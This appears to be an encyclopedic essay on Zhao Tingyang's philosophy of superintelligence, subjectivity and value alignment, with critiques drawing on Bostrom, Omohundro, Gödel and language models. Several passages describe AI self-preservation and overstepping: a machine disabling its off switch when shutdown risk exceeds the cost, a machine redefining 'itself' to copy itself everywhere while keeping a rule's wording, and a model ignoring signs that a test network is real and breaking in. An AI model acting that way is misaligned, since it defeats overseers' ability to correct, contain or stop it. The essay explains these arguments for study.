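# Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence and human subjectivity

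## Zhao Tingyang and his 2018 essay on AI

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), born in Guangdong in 1961, is a Chinese political philosopher who has written about artificial intelligence for about ten years. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body in Beijing, and works at its Institute of Philosophy. He fears a machine that could reflect on its own thinking and become a subject in its own right, and he thinks that giving it human desires and values would make it most dangerous. His view is unusual in that he worries little about machines being more capable than people.

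Zhao is best known for his theory of world order, which rebuilds the old Chinese political idea of tianxia, "all under heaven", as a model of a political order that includes the whole world and treats nobody as an outsider. In an interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024), he calls it an art of "changing hostility into hospitality" and hopes that it will help with technological risks, among other global problems. He was a fellow of the Berggruen China Center in 2018–19. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Tingyang Zhao* contrasts his theory with two Western ones, Samuel Huntington's clash of civilisations and Immanuel Kant's perpetual peace.

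His main writings on AI are these:

- 2018: 人工智能"革命"的"近忧"和"远虑" ("The near worries and distant concerns of the AI 'revolution'"), an essay.
- 2019: an essay on how a machine could become conscious of itself, in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*.
- 2022: 人工智能的神话或悲歌 (*The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*), a short book in ten chapters.
- 2026: 当AI独立思想 (*When AI Thinks Independently*), a revision of that book for the age of large language models.

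### Superintelligence, subjectivity and alignment

Most authors define superintelligence by what it can do. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (2019) uses the term for an intelligence that surpasses humans in intellect and other respects, and that might dominate, enslave or even exterminate them. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) criticises the common picture in which AI progresses continuously from narrow systems through general ones to superintelligence.

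In a 2026 interview with the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Zhao describes superintelligence as an AI that has become an independent subject. 中国军网 (China Military Online) carried the interview in October under the title *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* ("Can AI one day gain subjectivity and truly surpass humans?"). He describes specialised AI as AI that does one kind of work, such as mathematics, programming or engineering, and he thinks it is the best and safest kind. General AI, which he says does not yet exist, would manage and coordinate all the separate abilities.

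A subject is a being that thinks, judges and chooses for itself, and subjectivity is the status of such a being. Zhao ties it closely to self-consciousness, by which he means knowing who one is and having a free will and choices of one's own. People who follow common usage and define superintelligence by capability can track progress towards it with test scores, but on Zhao's definition no score could show that a system is superintelligent. A system that proved theorems beyond the reach of every living mathematician could still be a very strong specialised AI. Capability remains part of his account, however. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the 2022 book, Zhou reports that Zhao's super AI both outperforms general AI and possesses self-consciousness.

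Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions or values that people want them to have. The idea had reached Chinese readers before Zhao's essay. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), from 2016, describes a proposal by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell to turn human values into programmable code. Zhao objects to the aim itself because he regards values as one of the things people fight over. He writes that making AI share our values "may very well be a suicidal mistake" (quoted in Bertrand 2026, *What's left for us after AI?*).

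### Four worries for the near term

The title of the 2018 essay plays on a line from the *Analects* of Confucius: whoever has no distant concerns will surely have worries close at hand. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who sent out weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI, translated the essay into English. He introduces it in *The Bostrom of China?*, where he names four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons.

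Philosophers usually approach the self-driving car through the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Xu, in *人工智能必须考虑风土性因素* ("AI must take local factors into account"), complains that Western scholars who start there go back and forth between theories of duty and theories that add up the good and bad results. According to Ding, Zhao treats the car's paradox as separate from the trolley problem. Ding does not give Zhao's reason, but the public debate of those years suggests one difference between them. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive said that the company's self-driving cars would put their own occupants first, and the company backed down after an outcry. As Nautilus noted in *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018), drivers want this protection even though people agree in principle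 that cars should save as many lives as possible. Unlike the bystander, a carmaker must fix the rule long before any crash and then sell a car that may sacrifice its passenger, so few people might buy a car that follows the right answer to the trolley problem even if society agreed on that answer.

Zhao is calmer than many about unemployment itself. He has argued that the industrial revolution, automation and the internet each destroyed jobs and then created others, moving people from production into services and knowledge work, and he expects AI to do the same. But he thinks the experience of labour is irreplaceable. People have bodies, and much of their life consists of work, dealings with others and entertainment. If machines take over the work and the dealings, only entertainment remains, and Zhao expects people to tire of it. In the *Guangming Daily* interview, he credits Marx on this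 point, saying that labour seems to be the one thing people can do forever without getting bored, which is why Marx took it for the human essence.

The 2018 essay is more critical of Marx. In Ding's summary, Zhao faults him for failing to predict high technology. How far this criticism holds depends on what counts as high technology. Marx's notebooks of 1857–58 describe an automatic system of machinery that workers merely watch over, so he foresaw production with very little labour, though not machines that also do the watching.

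Zhao's reassurance about jobs looks weaker now than it did in 2018. Earlier machines pushed people out of fields and factories into offices, where no machine could do the work. A language model, however, can do the new work too. His claim that new jobs will keep appearing is also in some tension with his claim that the experience of labour will vanish, because people in new jobs would still be working. He could reply that only physical labour will disappear, as he sometimes says, but then everyone who works at a desk should already feel the boredom he predicts.

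Zhao's third worry is that AI could become an all-purpose system that supplies every service a person needs. People would then depend on the system instead of one another, and Zhao expects that they would lose interest in one another too. Human beings built up the meaning of their lives together over thousands of years, through shared experience, literature, religion and thought, and he doubts that a technical system could replace that meaning. His worry rests on a Confucian definition of the human being, which he prefers to the Greek definition of man as a rational soul. By the Confucian definition, an organism is fully human if and only if it recognises others as human. Estranged people who no longer recognise each other therefore lose part of what makes them human, as well as being lonely.

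People might still care about others whose services they no longer need. The very rich have long been able to buy almost any service, and they still marry, quarrel and give dinners. But other people provide those services, and they need the rich, if only for their money. Zhao's argument is stronger about the loss of *being* needed, which no amount of good service can make up for.

Ding's summary only mentions the worry about weapons. In the same year, Nautilus judged the potential harm from machines designed to kill far more urgent than accidents with self-driving cars. But weapons are important in Zhao's history of technology. In the *Guangming Daily* interview, he puts the dividing line at the nuclear bomb. He says earlier inventions promised a hopeful future, but from the bomb onwards people began to build things that exceed human control, including AI, which goes against the rational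 principle of avoiding risk.

Zhao has since described another social danger, which he thinks could ruin humanity before any machine does. Some goods, such as power and prestige, keep their value only while few people have them. If longer life and enhanced intelligence become such goods, a small class may hold on to them and never give up its position, and the majority may prefer mutual destruction to permanent inferiority. Zhao argues that people can accept differences in wealth more easily than differences in the kind of life they can have.

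### From ethics to ontology

In all these cases, humans are still in charge. They write the rule for the car, share out the work, and build or ban the weapon. They may decide badly, and ethics exists to help them decide better. Zhao's long-term worry is about something ethics takes for granted, that there are human subjects whose decisions count. He therefore treats it as a question of ontology, the study of what exists and in what way, as well as ethics.

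Zhao calls a change in the way humans exist an ontological event. In the *Guangming Daily* interview, his examples come mostly from the beginnings of civilisation: language, tools, agriculture and institutions. He considers language the greatest because it gave people a world of ideas beyond their natural existence. He places AI beside language because humans are trying to create a second, new kind of intelligence. As long as that intelligence lacks self-consciousness, Zhao regards it as a tool, however powerful. Once it has a will of its own, humans share the world with another subject, perhaps a superior one. Zhou reports that the 2022 book calls the resulting danger "de-existence", meaning that AI's existence could put human existence at risk.

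Zhao compares this with the story of creation. God gave up control of what humans thought and did when he gave them free will, but this did not threaten him because his power remained infinitely greater than theirs. Humans who made a self-conscious machine would also give up control, but to a creature stronger than themselves. The possibility that the creature might be kind does not reassure Zhao, because people under a benevolent ruler would still live without the sovereignty that, in his view, gives human existence its worth. He makes the same point in "Descartes machine", one of his cartoons printed with the interview, in which a robot says, "I am mind, you are body."

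He also blames the modern belief that people can make themselves into whatever they choose, which arose as modern philosophy freed them from God's authority and then from nature's. People who believe this will want to become the best possible version of themselves, and Zhao sees AI and gene editing as the logical end of that wish. He argues that the cult of the human subject may produce whatever dethrones the subject, just as medieval scholars who studied creation to understand God ended up producing the thinkers who dethroned him.

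Zhao draws on ontology for a norm as well as a diagnosis. He takes the notion of *shengsheng* (生生), the continuing and flourishing of life, from the *Book of Changes*, the ancient Chinese classic of divination. Ordinary practical reasoning weighs gains against losses, but under *shengsheng* nobody may take an action that threatens the continued existence of the human species, whatever its promised benefits. If such an action caused extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, whereas people can repeal a bad rule for self-driving cars after it causes crashes.

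The boundary is persuasive when extinction is at stake. It is harder to apply to the benevolent ruler, under whom humanity survives and only its status changes. There, Zhao must also assume that human life has little worth unless humans are the highest subjects, and his own comparison with God counts against this. For many centuries believers have held that a far higher being exists, and most have found meaning in that belief. He could reply that their God wanted them for something, while a superintelligence might have no use for people. His long-term worry would then become the fear of not being needed, which he had already raised about life among obliging machines.

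### "The Bostrom of China?"

Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the essay. He thought it important enough to give it a whole issue of the newsletter, partly to end what he called the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. He compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom only in his title, with a question mark, and does not argue for the comparison. It was a natural one for him to make, because he worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded and directed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had done more than any other book to make the subject respectable.

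Much of the comparison is accurate. Zhao and Bostrom are both philosophers who took superintelligence seriously when many academics considered it a subject for fiction, and both treat it as a threat to humanity as a whole. Their remedies are also similar. Zhao wants a device that destroys an AI if it tries to alter its own program, and Bostrom discusses tripwires that shut a system down at the first sign of danger. Zhao looks to a Tianxia system to address the political side of the problem, while Bostrom has written at length about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

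Zhao and Bostrom disagree about what makes a machine dangerous. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field, and it could do harm without consciousness or free will. In his best-known example, a machine given the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips pursues it too well and turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. In his view, almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. By Zhao's criteria, the paperclip machine would still be a tool and therefore safe. If Bostrom is right, Zhao has left out dangerous machines that are very capable but have no self. This is the most serious difference between them, and it also explains why they disagree about values. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal, so people must find a way to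 give it good ones, while Zhao hopes it will have no values or desires.

They also mean slightly different things by a threat to existence. Ding writes that Zhao sees superintelligence as an "existential risk", a term Bostrom popularized for the extinction of intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects. The term is not wrong, since a world in which humans live on under a machine's rule might fit the second part of that definition. But an English reader will probably think first of extinction, and in the *Guangming Daily* interview Zhao says that AI will most likely not exterminate humanity, because it would lose its richest source of material for thought and be bored to death.

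## How a machine could become self-conscious, and why human values would make it dangerous

The essay of 2018 assumed that a machine might one day have a will of its own. A year later Zhao asked what that would take. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, looks for the answer in language and in a mind's ability to examine its own rules. The Chinese title, 人工智能的自我意识何以可能？, has the form of Kant's questions about how some kind of knowledge is possible. Zhao too is after conditions, and he does not need to predict that a self-conscious machine will arrive. His argument runs roughly like this:

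1. AI becomes dangerous through self-consciousness, not through capability. Without it, a machine follows the rules that people gave it, however well it performs.
2. Human consciousness has two powers that a self-conscious machine would need. It can express anything at all, which makes everything a possible object of thought, and it can reflect on itself.
3. A mind that reflects on itself learns which rules it thinks by and where those rules give out.
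4. A machine that knew its own rules in this way would know how to replace them.
5. If it also invented a language as powerful as human language, it could reinterpret every program it runs.
6. It could then do whatever it wanted. If it had learned human desires, emotions and values, it would want the things people fight over, and it would be at its most dangerous.

Qin Zizhong (2022) of Hainan University quotes Zhao's description of the two powers in 人工智能的心智及其限度 ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"). According to Zhao, the power of expression makes consciousness the same size as the world, and reflection reveals the "meta-rules" of thought, and with them the limits of any system people think in.

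The machine may need a new language because programming languages are good for giving instructions but poor for discussing them. In a human language, a speaker can state a rule, quote it, doubt it and change what its words mean. Zhou reports that the 2022 book returns to the idea of a new language in its third chapter, where the machine uses it to rebuild and redefine all programs. If engineers forbade a machine to copy itself to another computer, for example, a machine with its own language might redefine "itself" to exclude copies, and then copy itself everywhere while still obeying the rule's wording.

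### The power to say no

Zhao ties consciousness to language because he believes thinking began when people became able to say no. The Berggruen Institute's *Zhao Tingyang* (2025), a report of a lecture he gave that March, describes what he thinks the invention of negation made possible. Before it, language could express only what was there. A cry can signal a tiger, but telling someone that there is no tiger requires a word like "not", and anyone who can think that has imagined a world different from the one in front of them. Negation therefore let people think about possibilities. It also let them speak of future events that did not yet exist and distinguish true from false. Finally, language became able to explain itself as well as describe things, and consciousness began to reflect on itself.

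Zhao cites formal logic and the inscriptions on oracle bones, the oldest Chinese writing, to support the idea that reasoning began with "not". Shang dynasty diviners did often carve a question in both positive and negative forms, such as "it will rain" and "it will not rain". But the oracle bones date from about 1200 BC, tens of thousands of years after people began to speak, so they cannot show which word came first. In logic, "not" and "and" are enough to define "or", "if" and the other basic connectives, while "not" cannot be defined using only "and" and "or". This shows that reasoning needs "not", but it doesn't show that reasoning began with it.

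Zhao's test requires a mind that can say no to its own rules. Negation alone would be far too easy a test for machines, because every computer chip contains vast numbers of circuits that only turn a yes into a no. Qin uses Descartes to connect simple negation with the ability Zhao requires. A person can reject what the senses deliver, then reject his own ideas, and finally doubt his own doubting. At that stage, Qin writes, thought can revise or even renounce its own purposes. A language model that refuses a request has not reached that stage, because its makers trained it to refuse. The model's fluent talk about its own rules is harder to account for using the 2019 essay, and Zhao's 2026 definition of subjectivity is stricter.

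### What a Turing machine can do

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 to define precisely what people do when they calculate by rule. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. A typical instruction is "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go to state 5." Given enough tape and time, such a machine can compute anything that a modern computer can. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can do the work of all the others by reading their instruction tables from its own tape.

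According to Zhou, Zhao classes all present AI systems as Turing machines and holds that they cannot properly handle self-reference or infinity. He contrasts them with a "super Turing machine", which would have subjectivity and free will and could modify its own programs to suit its needs.

Zhao is right that present AI consists of computations that a Turing machine could carry out, but he misidentifies its limits. A universal machine stores programs as text on its tape, so a program can read and rewrite programs, including itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can always obtain their own text and work on it. As for infinity, no computer can finish listing the prime numbers, but a computer can check Euclid's short proof that they never end, which is all a human reader does.

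Turing did find a real limit that involves self-reference. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes another program's text, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. But nobody has shown that human beings can answer the question for every program, so this limit does not separate people from machines.

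The correction strengthens Zhao's warning, because a machine doesn't need extraordinary computing power to rewrite its own rules; ordinary computers already allow it. But if rewriting them is that easy, it is no longer a sign of free will.

### Gödel's theorem and reflection

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any consistent system of axioms and rules that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. Every such system has a sentence in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel gave each formula and each proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that G has one, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G,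 which means that G is true.

Zhao treats Gödel's use of self-reference, in which arithmetic becomes its own topic and reaches its own limit, as a model of what a mind does when it reflects. In the 2025 lecture he recommended "Gödel-style self-reference" for the study of language and knowledge, and proposed examining our noun-centred way of thinking from the standpoint of verbs. According to the Berggruen Institute's report, this is not strictly Gödel's procedure but has a similar effect.

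The comparison with Gödel's theorem is a reasonable analogy, but it doesn't support a link between reflection and consciousness, because the sentence G refers to itself without being conscious. Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of the theorem as early as 1986. Zhao could make more use of what happens after someone finds the gap in the system. They can add either G or its negation as a new axiom, and the system stays consistent either way. The old rules don't determine which to add, which might seem to leave room for free will. But a program can also add axioms by following a further rule, so the theorem doesn't show that only a conscious being could extend the system.

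Qin finds the same theorem reassuring. AI is a formal system and formal systems are incomplete, so he expects human beings, who are more complex, to remain superior in overall ability. This does not follow, because a person can see that G is true only by first knowing that the system is consistent, and perhaps nobody knows that about a very complicated system. Qin also expects a system that combines many fields to be weaker in each of them than a specialised one, but general language models have repeatedly been exceptions.

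The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a better guide to Zhao's fourth step. This program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal. Ren Xiaoming and Li Xi, who studied such self-upgrading agents, think the agents give research on self-consciousness a programmable standard. They also find that the agents have logical limits, and credit them only with "functional consciousness". The Gödel machine rewrites its rules, as Zhao fears, but it judges each new rule by the goal it already has. Zhao's argument requires a machine that also questions its goal, and neither Turing nor Gödel helps to explain how it would start to do that.

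### Qin Zizhong's test

This gap is close to Qin's main complaint. He largely accepts Zhao's account of self-consciousness but objects that Zhao has only defined the human kind, and has shown neither how AI would acquire it nor how anyone could test for it. The missing process is forgivable in an essay about conditions. The missing test matters more, because people who believe that the danger begins with self-consciousness need some way to notice it. (The self-destruct mechanism that Zhao favours avoids the difficulty by reacting to attempts at self-modification.)

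Qin thinks computer languages are already expressive enough for a machine to become self-conscious, and that only reflection is missing. He expects reflection to develop when a machine has some freedom in how it learns. The programmers set a framework of goals but let the machine change some of them and choose its own route. If one route carries a 50% risk of losing an arm and another carries none, a machine that learns for itself to take the safe route already comes close, in function, to the judgement of a self-conscious person.

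Zhao does not want to use Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a questioner takes it for a human being. He argues that it rewards trickery and cannot detect whether the machine is aware of itself. His own test looks at choices and requires the machine to be able to rank outcomes for its goal, outcomes for itself, and the two against each other. The rankings must cover every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. The machine must also cope with unexpected events. It passes if independent judges can hardly ever tell its work from that of ordinary people.

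Qin illustrates the idea with Azhi, a robot forest ranger that has to act twice. Azhi is built on the principles of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but is also given a value for its own safety.

| Choice | Gain for the goal | Cost to Azhi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | −10 (program damaged) | 0 |
| Action 2 | 6 | −1 (less efficient) | 5 |
| Action 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
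| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next step after action 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Next step after action 3 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Next step after action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Azhi always takes action 1, it pursues its goal with no regard for itself, so Qin concludes that it is not self-conscious. He excludes action 4 because people have no use for a robot that only looks after itself. The routes through actions 2 and 3 both add up to 10. If training leads Azhi to the route through action 2, where it loses 1 instead of 3, Qin takes this as a sign that it cares about itself.

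A machine could pass this test with one line of code that chooses the highest total and, in a tie, the least damage. The test could also fail someone who is plainly self-conscious. A human ranger who knowingly risks death by walking into a fire to save a colleague has taken action 1. Qin offers the two-step case only as an illustration and allows for longer ones, but a longer test would still measure self-preservation. Jiang Yi, writing in Zhao's journal in October 2019, thought that this debate should start by separating consciousness from intelligence. Azhi is a good example of why, because it takes intelligent care of its hardware, but this doesn't show whether anything in it is conscious.

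### The case against human values

In the last step of his argument, Zhao claims that "all hostilities are based upon human desires and values". A self-conscious machine that could rewrite its rules but wanted nothing that people want would therefore have no reason to be hostile to them. On this view, the worst thing its makers could do is make it more human.

He put this more harshly in a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025, which the forum user nfultz (2026) quotes in English. He said human nature is "selfish, greedy, and cruel". AI does not have the selfish genes of carbon-based life, so it is closer than people are to the Confucian picture of a nature that is good from the start, but it might lose that innocence by imitating us.

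Most people who work on the problem are trying to give machines human values, which is what Zhao warns against. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call value alignment the dominant practice in the ethical governance of AI. They criticise it too, but because they fear that values will start to flow from machines to people. Some in China want to go further than alignment. Bertrand quotes Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and wants "to set a heart for machines". The Chinese word for heart, *xin*, covers thought and moral sense as well as feeling.

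Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defends giving them values in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to have good values of its own and to care about the people its actions affect. It also considers an alternative close to Zhao's, an AI that has no values of its own and only conforms to outside instructions. It grants that such an AI would be less likely to resist human control on the basis of its own values. Anthropic decides against such an AI mainly because, if it ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethics to restrain it, and because people have long experience of human-like minds and almost none of other kinds. But Anthropic does not fully trust the values it gives Claude, since for now it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight.

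The disagreement depends partly on what it means for a machine to "learn" human desires. Kant tells of King Francis I of France, who declared that he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. The two fought because they shared a desire, as Zhao would expect. But alignment researchers mostly mean that a machine should want people to get what they want. If Francis had wanted Charles to have Milan, they would not have fought over it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee. The robot should want the owner to have coffee, and should not want any for itself.

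Zhao's point about imitation still has some force against this. A language model first learns by predicting human writing, much of it by people competing for things they wanted for themselves. Its makers then train it towards the values they prefer, but they can't identify every habit it has absorbed. This is a good objection to how people currently build AI, though not to the aim of building a machine that wants people to do well.

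Zhao is also too pessimistic about what a machine would find in human values. In the same talk he observes that almost all religions demand restraint of desire, and he takes this as evidence of how dangerous our desires are. But the demand for restraint is also a human value, and so is the recognition of other people as human, which Zhao himself defines, in Confucian terms, as the mark of humanity. A machine that learned only greed from us would have missed both of these values.

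### Danger without human desires

Even if Zhao were right about human nature, a machine without human desires might not be safe. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that unless its designers took great care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety, because all of this would help it win at chess. Bostrom later used the same reasoning in his account of superintelligence.

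Suppose a machine scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not. People will switch it off before it finishes with probability *p*, and disabling the switch lowers its score by *c*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables the switch. It therefore does better to disable the switch whenever *p* is greater than *c*, even though nobody has given it a fear of death or a wish to survive.

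The calculation assumes that the machine's model of the world includes the switch, that the machine can reach it, and that its goal leaves out what people want. An ordinary chess program models only the board, which is a good reason to share Zhao's liking for specialised AI. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a wide range of settings, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Their proof applies to perfect strategies, which real models do not learn.

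Zhao might answer that a goal is already a kind of desire that people have put into the machine. If so, Omohundro's argument supports him, but Zhao's advice then rules out every AI that pursues a goal, including most of the useful ones. If he means only human passions such as greed and pride, a machine could lack them all and still have a reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro also expected machines to protect their goals from change, because a machine given a new goal would stop pursuing its present one. He saw this persistence as dangerous, whereas Zhao fears that a machine will renounce the purpose people gave it.

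Suppose testers ask a model to break into a company network that they say is simulated, but they have mistakenly connected the model to a real one. The model finds signs that the network is real, discounts them and carries on, because breaking in is its task. A system can do this without a self that examines its rules or wants something for itself, so Zhao's claim that the danger comes from self-consciousness, not capability, is too strong. He can still maintain that only a self-conscious machine could displace humanity as the ruling subject.

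## Language models and the loss of human subjectivity

Zhao describes that displacement in his 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhou explains that the myth is the arrival of a super AI that upsets people's standing as subjects, and that the elegy is for humanity, whose way of existing would undergo an ontological revolution. The "or" is slightly misleading, since both words describe the same event.

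ChatGPT appeared in November of that year. The 2026 edition is titled *When AI Thinks Independently*, with the old title as its subtitle. In the *Guangming Daily* interview about it, Zhao says that this time the wolf has really come. His view of how a machine knows things changed most between the editions. In 2023 he asked in the title of an essay whether GPT had advanced any philosophical question (GPT推进哲学问题了吗). By 2026 he thought that language models had at least revived an old one, the dispute between empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, and apriorists, who hold that the mind has some knowledge, such as logic, independently of experience. He says that most people who like philosophy side with the apriorists, and that they underestimated empiricism because human beings gather too little data and calculate too slowly to show what it can do.

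### Compression, prediction and correction

Zhao divides a language model's thinking into three tasks and credits a mathematician with the method for each: Andrei Kolmogorov for compressing information, Andrei Markov for predicting what comes next, and Thomas Bayes for correcting the predictions.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Zhao uses this idea to define understanding as grasping a thing's structure, which means having the shortest description of it. He thinks a language model understands language in this way without knowing what the words refer to, and that it therefore speaks more correctly than at least 95% of people.

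Training pushes a language model towards compression, though no model does quite what Kolmogorov defined, because no program can find the shortest description of every text. If the model gives the next word in a text a probability *p*, a computer can use the model to store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1024. Training lowers the average number of bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. This part of Zhao's account fits well, although a true shortest description would have to include the model itself, which is enormous.

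Markov's method fits language models less well. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the present state, however the process got there. Zhao thinks that AI turns all its data into present data and predicts from correlations, with no need to understand the history. A simple chain that used only the last word might continue "The keys on the table" with "is", whereas a language model also uses "keys" and continues with "are". The model is still a Markov chain if its present state includes all the text it can use, but so is any process with a memory if the state includes that memory.

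Zhao compares Bayes's rule to gambling. The gambler bets, sees the result, adjusts the odds and bets again, without end. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that a coin is loaded and lands heads 80% of the time, and that otherwise it is fair. It then lands heads once. The chance that it is loaded rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 29%.

Ten heads in a row would take it to about 96%. Zhao is impressed by how fast a machine can do this. According to a Chinese proverb, each fall into a ditch makes a person one bit wiser, and at that rate people would not learn much in ten thousand years. Punning on the Chinese words for "one" and "hundred million", he says AI can take a hundred million falls in a day.

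Training is fast but not really Bayesian. A Bayesian keeps a probability for every hypothesis, whereas a model in training has one set of numerical weights, which the training program repeatedly adjusts to make the right next words more likely. For most models, these adjustments stop when training ends. A model still adapts to what it reads within a conversation, and Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that this resembles Bayes's rule.

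The computer scientist Guo Yike (2026), interviewed in *在碳硅纪元重新定义"生而为人"* ("Redefining what it means to be human in the carbon–silicon era"), gives the same Bayesian account of brains and machines. Both make predictions and reduce the mismatch between those predictions and what they observe, either by revising their beliefs or by acting on the world. If he is right, people and machines learn in much the same way, and the only difference Zhao has found between them is speed.

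### Two criticisms from Chinese philosophers of language and mind

Xu Yingjin (2025) of Fudan University, in *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models*, agrees with Zhao that these models are empiricist and considers this a flaw. David Hume thought that the mind builds ideas out of simple impressions through repetition and association, and Xu sees the same approach in language models. Engineers split text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and use statistics to place related tokens near each other.

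Xu takes his main objection from the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), who denied that experience consists of unchanging pieces. Perception changes as a habit forms, and someone who reads Chinese scans a Chinese page differently from someone who does not. Xu concludes that a machine built on fixed tokens and averages cannot match people where data are scarce. His examples include the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, who starts doing geometry after a few minutes with Socrates, and the name taboos of imperial China, which let a ruler change everyone's vocabulary at once.

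Models handle the taboo better than Xu expects. A user can tell a model in one sentence to avoid a certain character, and it will usually comply even if the statistics of usage have not changed. Tokens also have no fixed meaning inside a modern model. Each layer of the network recalculates a token's representation from the tokens around it, so "bank" has a different representation beside "river" than beside "loan".

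The slave boy is a better example for Xu, although he too already had years of experience and spoke Greek well. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while large models train on trillions. In praising empiricism, Zhao assumes an unlimited supply of data, but Xu points out that the easily gathered text on the internet is running out. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a program can check a model's attempts and so provide new training data indefinitely.

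Zhao compares a language model to someone who has a coded message but no codebook. The model can work out how the signs relate to one another, but it does not know the world they describe. The linguist Yuan Yulin (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"), thinks a model can learn much about that world from text. He analyses sentences containing "table" and "hungry" to show that a language model can learn from them how people deal with objects and sensations, and so build an approximate model of the world.

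The history of decipherment mostly supports Yuan. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, without a codebook, largely from patterns in how its signs were used. But he also had to go beyond those patterns and guess that some words were the names of Cretan towns. Zhao expects future "world models", which would learn directly from the world, to write their own codebook. They might then translate human experience into their own language, but he thinks they would not have that experience.

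### Can AI deduce and create?

Zhao says that AI cannot deduce, that is, draw conclusions that must be true if the premises are. It can only infer and keep correcting itself. He thinks that with enough data this process can get arbitrarily close to necessary truth, and that this explains how AI has solved mathematical problems that people had long been unable to solve.

*Guangming Daily* announced Zhao's interview on 23 September 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that two weeks later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody should expect a fast method. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by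 fixed rules.

Endless correction does not produce proofs of this kind. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, up to any whole number above 1, at least half of the numbers have an odd number of prime factors. This is true up to 906,150,256 but fails at the next number. Checking the first nine hundred million cases would have given strong evidence for a false conjecture, whereas a proof in Lean covers every case.

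Zhao could reply that Lean did the deducing, and that the model only guessed until it found steps that Lean would accept. This is partly right, because a model chooses its words by probability and can make a mistake at any line. But mathematicians also guess first and check afterwards, and nobody says that they cannot deduce. Guo remarks that aeroplanes fly even though they do not flap their wings. Likewise, a machine that reaches valid proofs by an unfamiliar route is still deducing.

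Zhao's argument about creativity is stronger. He calls AI's paintings, poems and music "creative performance". He thinks rearranging known material is only work, and that creation has to bring something out of nothing, such as a new problem or a new kind of experience. He adds that most human thinking is work too, so people are in no position to laugh at AI.

The Unique Games proof makes this distinction hard to apply. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If using known material makes a result mere work, then no mathematician has ever created anything, because every proof starts from existing axioms. But a human, Subhash Khot, posed the conjecture in 2002 and saw that it was worth proving. Zhao thinks AI still lacks this ability to raise new questions or concepts.

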